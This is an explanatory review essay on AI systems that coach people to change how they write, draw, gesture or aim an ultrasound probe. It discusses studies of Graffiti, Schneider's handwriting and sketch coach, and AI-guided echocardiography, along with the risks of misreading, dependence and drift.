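# AI systems that change how people give them input, and the risk of misreading what people meant

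## What it means to change the person and leave the model alone

When a computer misinterprets what someone has written, said or drawn, its makers can improve the program or get the person to write, speak or draw differently. Palm Computing took the second approach in 1994, when it released Graffiti, an alphabet of simplified letters for handheld computers operated with a stylus. Handhelds of the time could not reliably read ordinary handwriting. Apple's Newton was designed to, but its mistakes became jokes in the comic strip Doonesbury. Palm's designers gave up on training the device to understand its owner and decided instead that "they'd train you to understand it", as O'Reilly's *Typing Without a Keyboard*, a chapter of a guide for Palm owners, puts it.

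A Graffiti writer makes almost every letter with one unbroken stroke. Most of the shapes resemble Roman capitals, though a few, such as A and T, lose their crossbars. The letter ends when the pen lifts, so the software never has to work out whether a vertical line is a finished l or the beginning of a t. Pen-Based Computing's *Graffiti Marks the Writing on the Wall* (1994), a trade report on the launch, remarked that the scheme "shifts a bit of the burden from the computer to the user". Jeff Hawkins, who designed Graffiti, expected people to accept that burden in return for predictability. In a passage from his book, reproduced in the blog post *Unpredictability and recognition systems* (2006), he points out that people had already learned to type, even though it is hard, because typing is fast and reliable. When ordinary handwriting recognition fails, the writer has no idea why. A Graffiti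 error means that the writer made the wrong stroke and can learn from it. Palm's Pilot, which came with Graffiti, sold more than a million units in its first 18 months, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Jeff Hawkins*.

*The Immediate Usability of Graffiti* (MacKenzie and Zhang, 1997) measured how quickly people learned Graffiti. Twenty-five staff and students at the University of Guelph, none of whom had used a pen computer, studied a chart of the letters for one minute and then wrote the alphabet five times without looking at the chart. The software converted 86% of the letters correctly, with each letter weighted by how common it is in English. Accuracy rose to 97% after five minutes of practice and was still 97% a week later.

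However, writing A to Z in order is an easy test. *Comparing the Immediate Usability of Graffiti 2 and Virtual Keyboard* (Költringer and Grechenig, 2004) describes a test in which twelve people entered ordinary sentences using a revised Graffiti in which four letters need two strokes. Their error rate was 19%, compared with 4% on an on-screen keyboard. All but one still said they would rather use Graffiti 2, which felt closer to handwriting. Other people never got used to the original Graffiti. The Journal of Accountancy told a reader whose notes kept coming out as gibberish that many PalmPilot owners had the same complaint, and recommended a folding keyboard.

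### The general problem

Graffiti is one settlement of a trade-off that Schneider (2020), in *Humans learn too*, wrote down as an optimisation problem. A person gives a fixed model (one whose parameters stay unchanged while the person adapts) some input x, such as a drawing, and means y by it. A coach, which is software that shows or tells people how to change their inputs, looks for a changed version x′ that the model reads correctly, that costs the person little effort and that stays close to x. In simplified notation, it looks for the x′ with the lowest total cost:

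cost(x′) = a · R(x′, y) + b · E(x′) + c · D(x, x′)

R is high when the model is unlikely to read x′ as y. E is the effort of producing x′, which Schneider measures for a drawing by how far the hand travels. D is the distance between x′ and what the person first produced. The weights a, b and c set how much each aim counts, and Schneider leaves the user to choose them.

The aims conflict. A shorter stroke takes less effort but carries less information, and two letters simplified far enough look the same. Staying close to what the person already did conflicts with both other aims, since every improvement departs from it. In MacKenzie and Zhang's test, for example, after writers had studied for one minute, the software recognized only 36% of their Vs as V and read 54% as U, because it could distinguish the two letters only if the writer made the V in one particular way. Practice raised the share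 recognized correctly to 92%, but a week later it had fallen to 81%, roughly what one would expect of a stroke that goes against habit.

Designers can also deliberately give up resemblance to ordinary letters. Unistrokes, an alphabet that came out a year before Graffiti, assigns straight lines to common letters such as E and T, mostly without regard to their Roman shapes. In *Graffiti vs. Unistrokes*, Castellucci and MacKenzie (2008) gave each alphabet to five students for twenty sessions. The Unistrokes group started at 43 backspaces per hundred characters and fell to 16 by the last session, while the Graffiti group stayed at about 26 throughout. Unistrokes letters were also quicker to draw, and final speeds were 15.8 words a minute for Unistrokes and 11.4 for Graffiti, though with so few people the overall difference in speed was not statistically significant. Resemblance to ordinary letters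 seems to make an alphabet easier to start using, but it may lead to slower writing and more corrections later.

If c is zero, the optimal solution is the same ideal letter for everybody. Schneider objects that people find small changes easier to learn and that a single prototype works against human diversity. Graffiti comes close to a single prototype, with little more than one approved shape per letter for every customer.

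### Recognition and interpretation

So far "reading correctly" has meant getting the letter right. *Human-to-AI Coach* (Schneider, 2020) distinguishes recognition, which extracts the information in a signal, such as which word someone said, from interpretation, which uses that information in its context to decide what to do. Speech researchers made much the same distinction in the 1990s. *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, a survey from that period, contrasts telephone systems that handled collect calls by spotting a few key words with systems that handle enquiries about flights or bank balances, which have to work out what the caller wants.

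A system can recognise input correctly and still misinterpret it. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, tested 30 configurations of models that take in video and sound together. They used 1,000 short scenes in which the same words can call for different help. For example, a speaker who asks what to do with the empty space at the centre of a table wants room to work if they are busy painting, but somewhere to show the finished pictures if guests are looking at them. The best-scoring model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, passed 74.4% of the judgements on whether it had addressed the right person and request in a suitable form, but only 42.6% of those on whether its answer fitted the facts and constraints of the scene. Both measures lie on the interpretation side of Schneider's line, so parts of interpretation can fail separately.

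Designers can also let the person check the interpretation. In *Say It or Grab It?*, Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets people wearing a mixed-reality headset rearrange virtual windows by talking. A language model turns each spoken request into goals and constraints for the layout, and the system prompts the person for clarification when a request is unclear. It also summarizes its interpretation of the request, and the person can refine, replace or undo the command after seeing the result.

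The distinction matters in practice for a coach. Graffiti lessons improve only recognition. A person can learn to form every letter perfectly, or pronounce every word as the software requires, and still get the wrong result.

### How a person gets changed, and what else a designer could do

A coach may change people by showing them a better version of their own input, as Schneider's software does with drawings. Instruction is more general, as with the Graffiti chart, which gives everyone the same rules. In steering, designers choose the system's actions or displays to influence what the person does next, and the person may not notice. People also adapt without a coach, in response to whatever produces errors or rewards. Castellucci and MacKenzie saw this in students who could call up a chart at any time but preferred to guess and check when a letter kept failing.

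Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, compared steering people's wording by example with correcting it through error messages. In the experiment, 48 adults ran a stock-control program by speaking or typing ordinary English, which a hidden experimenter translated into commands. The program always used the same few words and phrases, in the hope that people would copy them. Half of the participants could word requests as they liked, and about 35% of their messages matched the program's style, although 78% used its verbs. The other half, who had not been told of any restriction, got an error message repeating the program's own wording whenever they strayed from its style. About 90% of their first attempts at each task conformed, but each person had some ten messages rejected. Both groups felt more positive about computers afterward, so designers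 can learn little from people's satisfaction about how much they have had to adapt.

A maker who retrains the model instead changes its parameters to suit the habits people already have, and people carry on as before. Zoltan-Ford thought the equivalent approach of her day, programming the computer to accept every wording, was not particularly useful because there would always be another phrasing the designer had not foreseen. Large language models have largely removed that obstacle, as the headset system shows, and much of the difficulty now lies in working out what people mean.

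Software can also rewrite the input before it reaches the model, as some image generators do with users' prompts, often without the users seeing the change. People then keep giving input the same way and don't learn what went wrong.

A clarifying question collects more information about the current request without changing the model or the person's habits. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that asks only about the part it is unsure of, for instance what the speaker said before the words "so we", and uses the reply to repair the transcript. The recogniser can mishear the reply too, as the paper's own examples show. Questions also take time, so *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, expects an agent to clear up ambiguity above all before it changes a record or does something irreversible, and lets it skip the question for a simple lookup unless the lookup fails.

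### Where the intended meaning comes from

The formula above contains y, the intended meaning, so it matters how the system obtains it. In a practice exercise, someone supplies it. MacKenzie and Zhang knew that the twenty-second letter was meant to be a V because they had asked for the alphabet. Zoltan-Ford's participants worked through 30 memos that told them what to do. Schneider's coach receives the correct label along with each drawing, and he acknowledges in *Human-to-AI Coach* that software given the label could in principle ignore the drawing and return a standard specimen. High accuracy for the coach's suggestions is therefore unsurprising.

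In live use, the system is not given y, the label for what the person meant. It has to guess y from the surrounding words, from what the person deletes and redoes, or from a direct answer, and it may guess wrong. Suppose someone writing a note means V but makes a stroke that the recogniser reads as U. If a coach took the recogniser's output as its label, it would show the person how to make a better U instead of a better V. R would fall and the recogniser would become more confident, but the person would be learning to write the wrong letter clearly. The error would not show up in the formula, because y itself would be wrong.

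There may be no settled y to find. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) lists as one source of misunderstanding the speaker who starts talking before forming a definite meaning, and it treats this as the ordinary case in conversation. The headset users studied by Elahimanesh and colleagues fit this description, since they rarely left a spoken command as it was and often refined or replaced it once they saw what it did. With such users, a suggestion from the system may help form the intention it is supposed to serve, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the system understood what they wanted or led them to want it.

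There is little research on this point. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on systems and people that adapt to each other and found that only ten modelled any uncertainty about the human side.

### Misreading, dependence and drift

Misreading is the system acting on a meaning or goal that the person did not intend. MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots' Stupidity* (2016) describes an early fault in Siri, Apple's voice assistant. When a user asked Siri to call them an ambulance, it got every word right but replied that it would call them "an ambulance" from then on. Apple soon fixed the fault, which was easy to spot. A person has much less to notice when a coach quietly improves the wrong letter.

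Dependence means performing well only while the coach is present, or losing the skill to work without it. A driver depends on their phone if, after a year of following its spoken directions to the office, they can't find the way without it. Taking the help away tests for dependence. When MacKenzie and Zhang took away their chart, average performance held after a week, although one person fell from 97% to 81%.

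Drift is a gradual change in people's behaviour towards what the machine recognises or rewards, away from what they would otherwise do. For example, Karpel (1999), in *It's Palm, Not Palmer*, warned examiners of disputed documents that regular users of Graffiti might carry features of its alphabet over into their writing on paper. Writing As without crossbars on a shopping list is harmless, but it shows a limit of the closeness term D, which compares one suggestion with one input. If the person adopts the suggestion, the next round starts from there, so a long run of small changes can take them far from where they began.

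A single session can reveal a misreading, but dependence and drift appear only over repeated use. Just 11 of the 50 works in Moghaddam and Alipour's review observed people beyond a single episode.

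## Handwriting and sketching: a coach for a fixed recogniser

Johannes Schneider, an information systems researcher at the University of Liechtenstein, developed his coach in two papers, *Human-to-AI Coach*, on handwritten digits, and *Humans learn too*, on sketches. The second (Schneider, 2020) describes the work as among the first of its kind, which is fair if the category is defined narrowly. Researchers on muscle-controlled devices had already found that people given continuous feedback learn to make gestures a classifier can tell apart, as Bicer, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2023) recount in *User Training with Error Augmentation for sEMG-based Gesture Classification*. Schneider added the explicit trade-off and software that searches for the best compromise.

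### Redrawing digits

The recogniser in the first paper is a small neural network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. It classifies 95.97% of the 10,000 test digits correctly, and Schneider does not change it after training. The coach is a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short numerical code and rebuilds it from that code. Rebuilding tends to smooth away oddities. This autoencoder also receives the digit the writer intended as a label. Schneider preferred it to other image generators because its output stays close to its input, and he wanted to show writers how to change their own digit rather than give them a new one.

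During training, the coach learns to minimise a weighted sum of four penalties. The first measures departure from the original by adding up the change in each pixel's brightness. Schneider uses absolute differences rather than squared ones because making a digit legible can mean turning some pixels from black to white. With absolute differences, one such pixel adds as much to the penalty as ten pixels that each change by a tenth. With squared differences, it would add ten times as much as those ten pixels combined.

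The classification penalty rises as the recogniser gives less probability to the correct label. The ink penalty is the total brightness of the new image, which roughly measures the effort of writing it because the digits are white on black.

The last penalty is for digits that don't look like real handwriting. Without it, the coach might produce images that suit the recogniser but don't look like anything a person would write. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real handwriting from the coach's output, and the penalty is lower when the discriminator assigns a higher probability that a digit is real.

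Schneider added the other penalties to closeness one at a time. The table gives some of his results, with change and ink relative to the coach that minimises closeness alone.

| Penalties used | Digits read correctly | Change from original | Ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness only | 96.09% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Plus classification, low weight | 99.94% | 1.5 | 99% |
| Plus classification, high weight | 100% | 3.4 | 88% |
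| Plus ink, moderate weight | 94.58% | 1.3 | 84% |
| Plus ink, high weight | 11.35% | 5.4 | almost none |
| Plus realism, high weight | 93.18% | 1.8 | 99% |

The rise from about 96% to over 99.9% proves little, because it measures how often the recogniser correctly read the coach's own pictures, none of which a person had drawn. The coach also had the label for every test digit, so it could have done just as well by printing a stock 7 for every 7. Only the closeness penalty discouraged this, and it restrained the coach less as accuracy rose. The perfect score came with more than three times as much change as the baseline. The coach with the heaviest ink penalty found a different shortcut, which was to leave the page blank and use no ink.

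Schneider also looked at the pictures and found that some had turned into other digits. With closeness alone, a 6 came out looking like a 0 and a 7 looked more like a 9. Adding the ink penalty wrongly turned two digits into 0s. With the classification penalty, one 4 became easy to confuse with a 9, even though the recogniser accepted nearly everything the coach produced at that setting. This last case is the most awkward for a coach, because the software might recognise a writer's copy of that 4 while other people found it confusing.

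Using all four penalties together gave the best pictures. The realism term reduced the blur that the classification term caused, and the ink term limited the extra brightness. Schneider left open how to present the results to a writer, for instance whether to highlight the differences or explain them in words.

### Moving the points of a sketch

In *Humans learn too*, the input is the path of the hand, stored as a sequence of points. The software improves one sketch at a time in small steps, using the fixed recogniser to guide the search. It can move, remove or reorder points. Removing a stray point might straighten a wobbly line and shorten the hand's path. Drawing the strokes in a different order might reduce the movement between them without changing the picture. Because the result is a path and not just an image, the software can also give instructions for drawing it.

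Schneider caps the distortion at 20%, which stops the search from producing a different drawing. He also adds random noise to the optimised sketches, to represent the unsteadiness of a human hand, and checks whether the recogniser still reads them.

The noise test matters because changes that people cannot see can change a neural network's answer. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that mistook a doodle of a helicopter for a mushroom. Of four standard programs that alter an image until the network's answer changes, three adjusted a few pixels imperceptibly and the fourth found no solution. People given the same task added rotor blades. A coach that worked like the programs would have nothing to teach, because people cannot practise an invisible change.

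Working with strokes reduces this problem. *SketchXAI* (2023) moves whole strokes to show what would change a recogniser's prediction, and argues that viewers are more likely to notice a moved stroke than a few jittered pixels. But strokes are not a complete protection. *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks* (2024) scores the importance of each stroke and uses those scores to attack sketch-reading models by removing a single small stroke. A suggestion can therefore look sensible and still depend on a detail that a hurried person would leave out.

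### What 200 people did with the suggestions

Schneider then recruited 200 participants to redraw sketches by hand. The recogniser correctly identified 54% of the redrawn originals and 68% of the redrawn optimised versions. A gap that large would be unlikely if the two kinds of sketch were equally easy to recognise (p < 0.02). This is much better evidence than the 99.9% for digits, because it shows that people could reproduce enough of the improvement to improve recognition.

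Ordinary users should not expect the full gain of 14 percentage points. Half of the original sketches were in the study because the recogniser had misclassified them, whereas its accuracy on sketches in general was 89.7%. If the whole gain came from the misclassified half, the gain within that half was 28 points. In ordinary use, only 10.3% of sketches would be misclassified, so the same improvement would add about 3 points to overall accuracy. The true figure could be higher if sketches that the recogniser already read correctly also became more robust to redrawing.

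Schneider also discarded poor redrawings. Some filtering is reasonable, since recruits may scribble anything to finish a task. But people who find a suggested shape awkward are likely to draw it badly, so the filter may remove their drawings, which an app would have to handle.

Participants were 1.7 seconds faster with the optimised sketches, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The paper's conclusion still mentions time saved, and its abstract states that people can "save time and cut on errors". The abstract of the journal version, Schneider (2022), claims fewer errors and less effort but no longer mentions time. If effort means the distance the hand travels, as in the earlier paper, the software reduces it by design, so the claim about effort is safer than the one about time but less informative.

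The task was copying, so it doesn't show whether anyone learned anything. A person might copy an optimised bicycle perfectly and go back to drawing their usual one the next day. Finding out would require a later test without the example.

### When the coach has to guess the label

When the user isn't practising, an app may have to take the recogniser's own guess as the label. The accuracy of Schneider's recogniser on sketches gives an idea of how often that label would be wrong.

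Suppose such an app receives 1,000 sketches. At 89.7% accuracy, the recogniser would guess about 897 correctly and 103 incorrectly. The coach would make the 897 clearer examples of their class and push the other 103 towards the wrong class.

This is worse than a coach that works nine times out of ten, because the recogniser already identified the 897 correctly, and every error that coaching might have corrected is among the 103. If everybody followed the advice perfectly, accuracy would still be 89.7%, but the recogniser would be more confident, including about its mistakes. An app that asked for confirmation whenever confidence was low would then ask less often, and would not ask about some of the sketches the recogniser had misidentified.

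Practice sessions avoid the problem. Delaney and colleagues could tell their participants that an image showed a 5 and that the program had taken it for a 3. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw requested objects, such as an avocado. A handwriting tutor or a short exercise during a device's first setup could work this way.

When people choose their own inputs, it takes work to label what they meant. Bicer and colleagues had people play small games by steering a figure with hand gestures, which a classifier read from their muscle activity. At first the screen told them which gesture to make. In the final games they planned their own moves, so an experimenter wrote down every gesture they attempted, and the team checked the notes against video. Most products can't collect labels this way because no experimenter is present.

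In some tasks, the task itself provides evidence of what the person intends. *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks* describes a drawing aid for novices who want to copy a particular photo. The software flags strokes that do not match the photo. The photo serves as the label for what the person meant to draw, provided the person wants a faithful copy. Someone who exaggerates a nose on purpose would presumably get the same warning as someone who misjudged it.

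An app can also learn which letter a person meant from a later correction. If someone deletes a U and tries again until the app shows a V, the app could store the first stroke and use it in a later lesson. This is safer than coaching immediately, although the person may have changed their mind about the word rather than corrected the letter.

### One ideal drawing for everyone

Even a coach with perfect labels could reduce the human diversity that Schneider wants to preserve. The 20% cap gives some protection, because a suggestion that has to stay near the original will probably not change habits such as whether someone crosses their sevens.

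But the cap limits the size of each suggestion, not its direction. Both people's drawings go through the same recogniser, which pulls them towards shapes it reads reliably. Suppose someone's 7 is 60 units from a standard 7 on the coach's scale, and the cap allows 20 units per suggestion. If the coach measures from the latest drawing each time, the person can reach the standard 7 after three suggestions, all within the cap. A designer could prevent this by saving a few of the person's earliest drawings and measuring from those instead. Schneider's tests deal with single drawings, so they don't measure how far a regular user's drawings would drift.

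The cap also conflicts with the noise test. A drawing changed just enough for the recogniser to accept it lies close to the boundary between two classes, where a shaky hand can easily push it back across, so larger changes are safer. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 computer science students to edit 50 misread digits so that a neural network would label them correctly. The network's confidence was 0.94 on average for the students' versions, against 0.66 for the best of four programs that also edited the digits. The students made far larger edits than three of the programs, and their digits ended up closer to standard examples.

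Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes they could. Their edits were smaller than the other students' but still larger than the three programs'. A cap therefore limits what the software suggests, but people who understand what was wrong may change much more than the software suggests.

To compare people with programs, Delaney and colleagues averaged all the students' edits of each digit. Averaging removes individual quirks, so it may have made the students' digits look more standard than they were, and it hides the differences that Schneider worries about losing. It cannot account for the size of the edits, though, because the average of several drawings is never further from the original than the drawings themselves are on average.

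The choice of which examples to show people may add to the pressure to conform. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, people whose drawing the system had failed to recognise saw either other people's drawings of the same object or similar-looking drawings of different objects. Only the drawings of the same object improved their understanding of the system. A designer who follows this result will show users typical drawings of an avocado, for example, which is a sensible way to teach them but also encourages them to draw like everyone else.

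### Coaching the hand or personalising the model

Some of the closest later tests of coaching involve people learning to control a computer through sensors on the arm. Bicer and colleagues divided 44 people into three groups. After a short calibration, two groups held each of eight gestures for 30 seconds while a live bar chart showed the classifier's probabilities, and they adjusted their hands to raise the bar for the correct gesture. The classifier stayed fixed during this training. One group saw the true probabilities. The other saw probabilities secretly altered to make the classifier look less certain, which the researchers hoped would lead people to make more precise gestures. The third group had no such training.

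The software raised each probability p to the power 0.75 and rescaled the results so that they added up to one:

displayed probability = p^0.75 / (sum of p^0.75 over all nine classes)

For example, if the classifier gave the intended gesture 60% and each of the other eight classes 5%, the chart would show about 45% for the intended gesture. The threshold for a successful gesture was 50%, so a successful gesture would appear to have fallen just short.

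Only the group with the altered chart improved significantly on its own baseline, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved (p = 0.665). The group with the altered chart had also started with the lowest average accuracy, which left it the most room to improve. Some of the improvement may have come from the classifier rather than the people, because the baseline classifier was trained on fewer examples than the one in the final games. The experiment does not rule out a benefit, but 44 people were too few to establish one, especially given how much their responses to the feedback varied.

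*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes coaching on a more capable system, a wristband built at Meta that reads muscle signals while the wearer writes with an imaginary pen. The team trained a single handwriting decoder on data from more than 6,500 people and tested it on 20 newcomers, who reached a median of 20.9 words a minute. The newcomers improved with practice, and a supervisor gave them spoken advice such as "write more continuously". Some also needed advice during the measured trials, so the result partly reflects help that an ordinary user would not have.

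Kaifosh and Reardon also adapted the decoder to individual users, which improved its handwriting performance by a further 16%. The model is then no longer fixed, and the designer has to collect labelled handwriting from each user to train it, but the person with the unusual 7 can keep writing it that way.

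## Ultrasound: software that guides an untrained operator's hand

Kaifosh and Reardon could adapt their decoder to people with unusual handwriting. Adapting the software helps less in ultrasound, because a badly aimed probe never captures the information. Huh and Park (2026) point out in *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of software for bedside scanning, that neither an expert nor an algorithm can recover what the operator failed to image. Several companies have therefore built software that coaches the person holding the probe.

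An ultrasound probe sends pulses of sound into the body and turns the echoes into a moving picture of one thin slice. Bone and air block the sound, so someone scanning a heart has to aim between the ribs and around the lungs, then slide, tilt and turn the probe until the slice cuts the heart in the right plane. Cardiologists rely on a set of standard views, such as the apical four-chamber view, which shows all four chambers together from the tip of the heart. The movements needed to reach a view differ from patient to patient, because chests differ in shape, hearts differ in position, and both move as the patient breathes or turns over.

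Skilled operators are also scarce. *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* (Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States has about 90,000 sonographers, the specialists who usually do the scanning, but more than five million nurses, family doctors and other staff who could use a cheap handheld probe if they could find the views.

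### How the guidance works

The operator chooses a view from a list. A neural network analyses the incoming images, estimates how far the probe is from the right position for that view, and displays the movement needed. In HeartFocus, made by the French company DESKi, an oval marks the probe's current position and a fixed white arrow marks the target. The oval appears only after the software has detected anatomical landmarks, so beginners must first find roughly the right place using a picture that shows where to put the probe. Once the image is good enough, they hold still and the software records a clip.

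Caption Guidance, from the American company Caption Health, gives instructions for moving the probe, shows image quality on a meter, and records automatically. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in February 2020 (Kumar and Blaivas, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*). It was the first US-authorised software to guide people in real time as they take medical images.

The quality meter corresponds to R in the first section's formula, the penalty for an input that the model is unlikely to read correctly. The closeness term D hardly applies here. Someone's own way of writing a 7 may be worth preserving, but cardiologists want the same view of the left ventricle from every nurse. The designer has to respect differences between patients rather than between operators.

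### What beginners achieved

In the study behind Caption Guidance's authorisation, eight nurses who had never used ultrasound scanned 240 patients, 30 each, at two American hospitals. They had first received one hour of teaching and done nine practice scans, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-guided echo helps novice nurses perform ultrasound*. Collecting ten views from a patient took them half an hour on average.

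A panel of experts found the scans adequate for judging the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of cases, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review written for sonographers, gives lower figures of 83.3% for the tricuspid valve and 57.5% for the size of the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body.

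Trost and colleagues used a similar design to test HeartFocus in Bordeaux and New York. Eight nurses had half a day of training, practised on up to nine patients, and then scanned 30 patients each. A sonographer or cardiologist scanned the same 240 patients without the software. Five other cardiologists reviewed every scan without knowing who had made it. They could judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the size of the right ventricle and the presence of significant fluid around the heart in every scan from both groups.

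Despite these perfect scores for whole examinations, the nurses' results for single views were weaker. The apical two-chamber view was of diagnostic quality in 82.5% of the nurses' examinations, compared with 98.3% of the experts'. That mattered little for the left ventricle, because several other views also show it. Judging the vena cava depends mainly on one view, which the nurses got right in 77.5% of patients and the experts in 98.3%, so the cardiologists could judge the size of the vein in only 78.3% of the nurses' examinations.

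The nurses could record a clip in three ways, and the results differed enormously:

| How the nurse recorded the clip | Clips of diagnostic quality |
|---|---|
| Automatically, when the image passed the software's test | 99.7% |
| "Best effort", keeping the best clip so far when none had passed | 93.9% |
| Manually | 40.5% |

The software records automatically only when the image has already met its standard, so the 59-percentage-point gap in the table doesn't measure how much automatic recording improves an image. Nurses presumably turned to manual recording mostly when the other two methods had produced nothing worth keeping, so the manual clips would come disproportionately from the hardest views and patients. The cardiologists almost always agreed with the software about the clips it passed (99.7%). Most of the clips that fell short of the software's standard were still good enough to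 use (93.9%), which suggests that its standard was stricter than the cardiologists'.

Both studies show that beginners can produce usable images with the software's help after brief training. Neither included nurses who scanned without guidance, so the studies don't show how much of the beginners' success was due to the software.

Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested software guidance for a trauma scan in *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*. They randomly assigned 30 nurses, nurse practitioners and emergency medical technicians, none of whom had used ultrasound, to work with or without the guidance. Each person scanned the same ten healthy volunteers, for 300 scans in all, looking at the space between the liver and the right kidney, where blood can collect after an injury. The software displayed a running quality rating and a prompt to hold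 still once the position was right, but it did not show which way to move the probe.

Three experts rated 84% of the guided scans as acceptable, compared with 68% of the unguided ones. So two thirds of the scans would probably have been acceptable without the software, which raised the share by about 16 percentage points. Guided scans took around 14 seconds longer, though most of the delay came in the first few rounds, while people were getting used to the display.

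The benefit of guidance software may depend on how well the operator can already handle a probe. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, a randomised trial, beginners using AI-equipped devices were faster and got better images than beginners using standard ones. But *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice* users reports better images only for experienced users. The researchers suspect that their novices lacked the hand skills to act on the feedback. Someone who can't yet tilt the probe without also sliding it, for example, would get little from an instruction to tilt it slightly. However, the sample was small enough that it could have hidden a benefit to novices.

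### A good picture and a missed answer

An expert who calls an image adequate means that someone could base a judgement on it. That judgement might still be wrong or make no difference to the patient. Huh and Park found that studies in this field commonly use adequacy as a substitute for diagnosis and that few report what happened to patients.

Trost and colleagues also compared heart measurements taken from the nurses' scans with those from the experts'. They report correlations above 0.60, which they class as strong, and some above 0.80. With a correlation of 0.60, the two measurements can still differ greatly for an individual patient, because one set accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other.

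Kane, Borgeson and colleagues tested diagnosis directly in *Smarter FoCUS*. Operators with no clinical or imaging experience used guidance software to scan 496 adults after a four-hour workshop. A second program estimated the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. Experts reviewed the 15.1% of scans that this program flagged as abnormal or could not interpret. The combined process detected 96.2% of the patients whose ejection fraction was below 40% and correctly cleared 95.4% of the others.

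Of the 496 people, 28 had such a low ejection fraction, so one more miss would have lowered the detection rate by nearly four percentage points. Because the condition was rare, only 54.3% of the people the process flagged had it. That is acceptable for screening, where a full examination follows. Results in a second group of 344 people were similar or better.

Results in intensive care were less encouraging. Gallant and colleagues, in *AI-Augmented Point of Care Ultrasound in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, gave novices two hours of training, half of it hands-on, and asked them to obtain two views of the heart within five minutes. The review *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* reports that about 96% of the scans were of diagnostic quality. In a separate group of patients in the same study, however, the AI's estimates identified only 56–70% of those with an ejection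 fraction of 40% or less. The errors may have come from the program that measured the heart rather than from the images. Even so, the 96% figure is a poor guide to how safely the system could rule out a weak heart.

Guided ultrasound software rarely misreads which view the operator wants, because the operator has picked it from a list. But the software has no information about why a doctor ordered the scan. Elnaeem warns that an image can score well on an automated quality meter without being adequate for the clinical question, and leaves that check to the sonographer.

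Suppose a paramedic scans someone after a car crash and gets a clear picture of the space beside the right kidney. The quality meter reads high, and the picture shows no blood. But the doctor wanted to know whether the patient was bleeding anywhere in the abdomen, and there could still be blood around the spleen or in the pelvis. Huh and Park raise the same concern about lung scans, which cover several zones of the chest. They want software to require a scan of every zone, so that a few good pictures don't give false reassurance about the rest.

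The meter can also misjudge quality. In *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, a randomised trial, images acquired by AI at first received lower ratings than images that sonographers had saved by hand. When the researchers used an improved model to choose again from the same recordings, the gap in ratings disappeared for many of the standard planes. The recordings already contained good images, but the first model had ranked others above them.

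The software is probably most likely to fail on patients with unusual anatomy, and the trials included few of them. Trost and colleagues excluded patients with known conditions that would limit a view, such as a deformed chest or a missing lung. Their sample of 240 patients was otherwise quite varied. Seventy per cent had a known heart abnormality and 50 patients were obese, and results did not differ significantly between weight groups. But only one patient had congenital heart disease, in which the chambers or vessels may be missing or in unusual places. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence of how the software behaves when the landmarks it relies on are not in their usual places. Chiu and colleagues' volunteers were all healthy, and none was obese.

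*AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* lists obesity, chronic lung disease and mechanical ventilation as the main conditions in which guidance works poorly. Kumar and Blaivas report that image-reading models often lose several points of accuracy when switched to another manufacturer's scanners, or from a hospital cart to a handheld probe. The Caption Guidance and HeartFocus trials each used a single type of scanner.

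These trials also fixed the list of views in advance, so drift could not show up in their results. A sonographer who notices something odd at the edge of the image may follow it beyond the standard views. It is unknown whether people who have always worked with a quality meter would do the same.

### Turning the guidance off

Most ultrasound trials never test operators without the guidance software, so they can't show whether operators have come to depend on it. The nurses in the Caption Guidance and HeartFocus studies had the software throughout. In *AI-enhanced guidance demonstrated improvement* (2025), a randomised trial with novices, the AI group had it in both training and testing.

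Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning curve analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted ultrasound*, also left the AI on while ten trainee anaesthetists learned to find a nerve behind the knee, and eleven others learned without it. Success rates did not differ significantly at any stage, and in the last five scans the group without AI was slightly faster, at 54 seconds against 61. Yet all ten trainees in the AI group, who had not yet been asked to scan without the AI, rated their confidence in applying the skill at the maximum of 5, compared with an average of 4.5 in the other group.

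Aronovitz, Hazan and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of real-time EF automatic tool on cardiac ultrasound performance*, came closer, partly by accident, to testing whether students could scan well without the tool. Medical students trained with an outline that turned green, yellow or red according to image quality, but it worked only in the apical four-chamber and five-chamber views. In the final examination, students with the tool scored a median of 26 out of 31, compared with 22 for the control group. They did significantly better on two individual views, the five-chamber view and the parasternal long-axis view, which is taken from beside the breastbone and in which the tool was inactive.

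The second result could mean that the students had learned something general about what a good image looks like. But they scored almost the same as the control group on showing the right structures in the four-chamber view, which the tool was built for. Results this uneven may simply mean that the groups differed. The researchers analysed only 60 of the 100 students and excluded, among others, those who ran over time or scored below 15.

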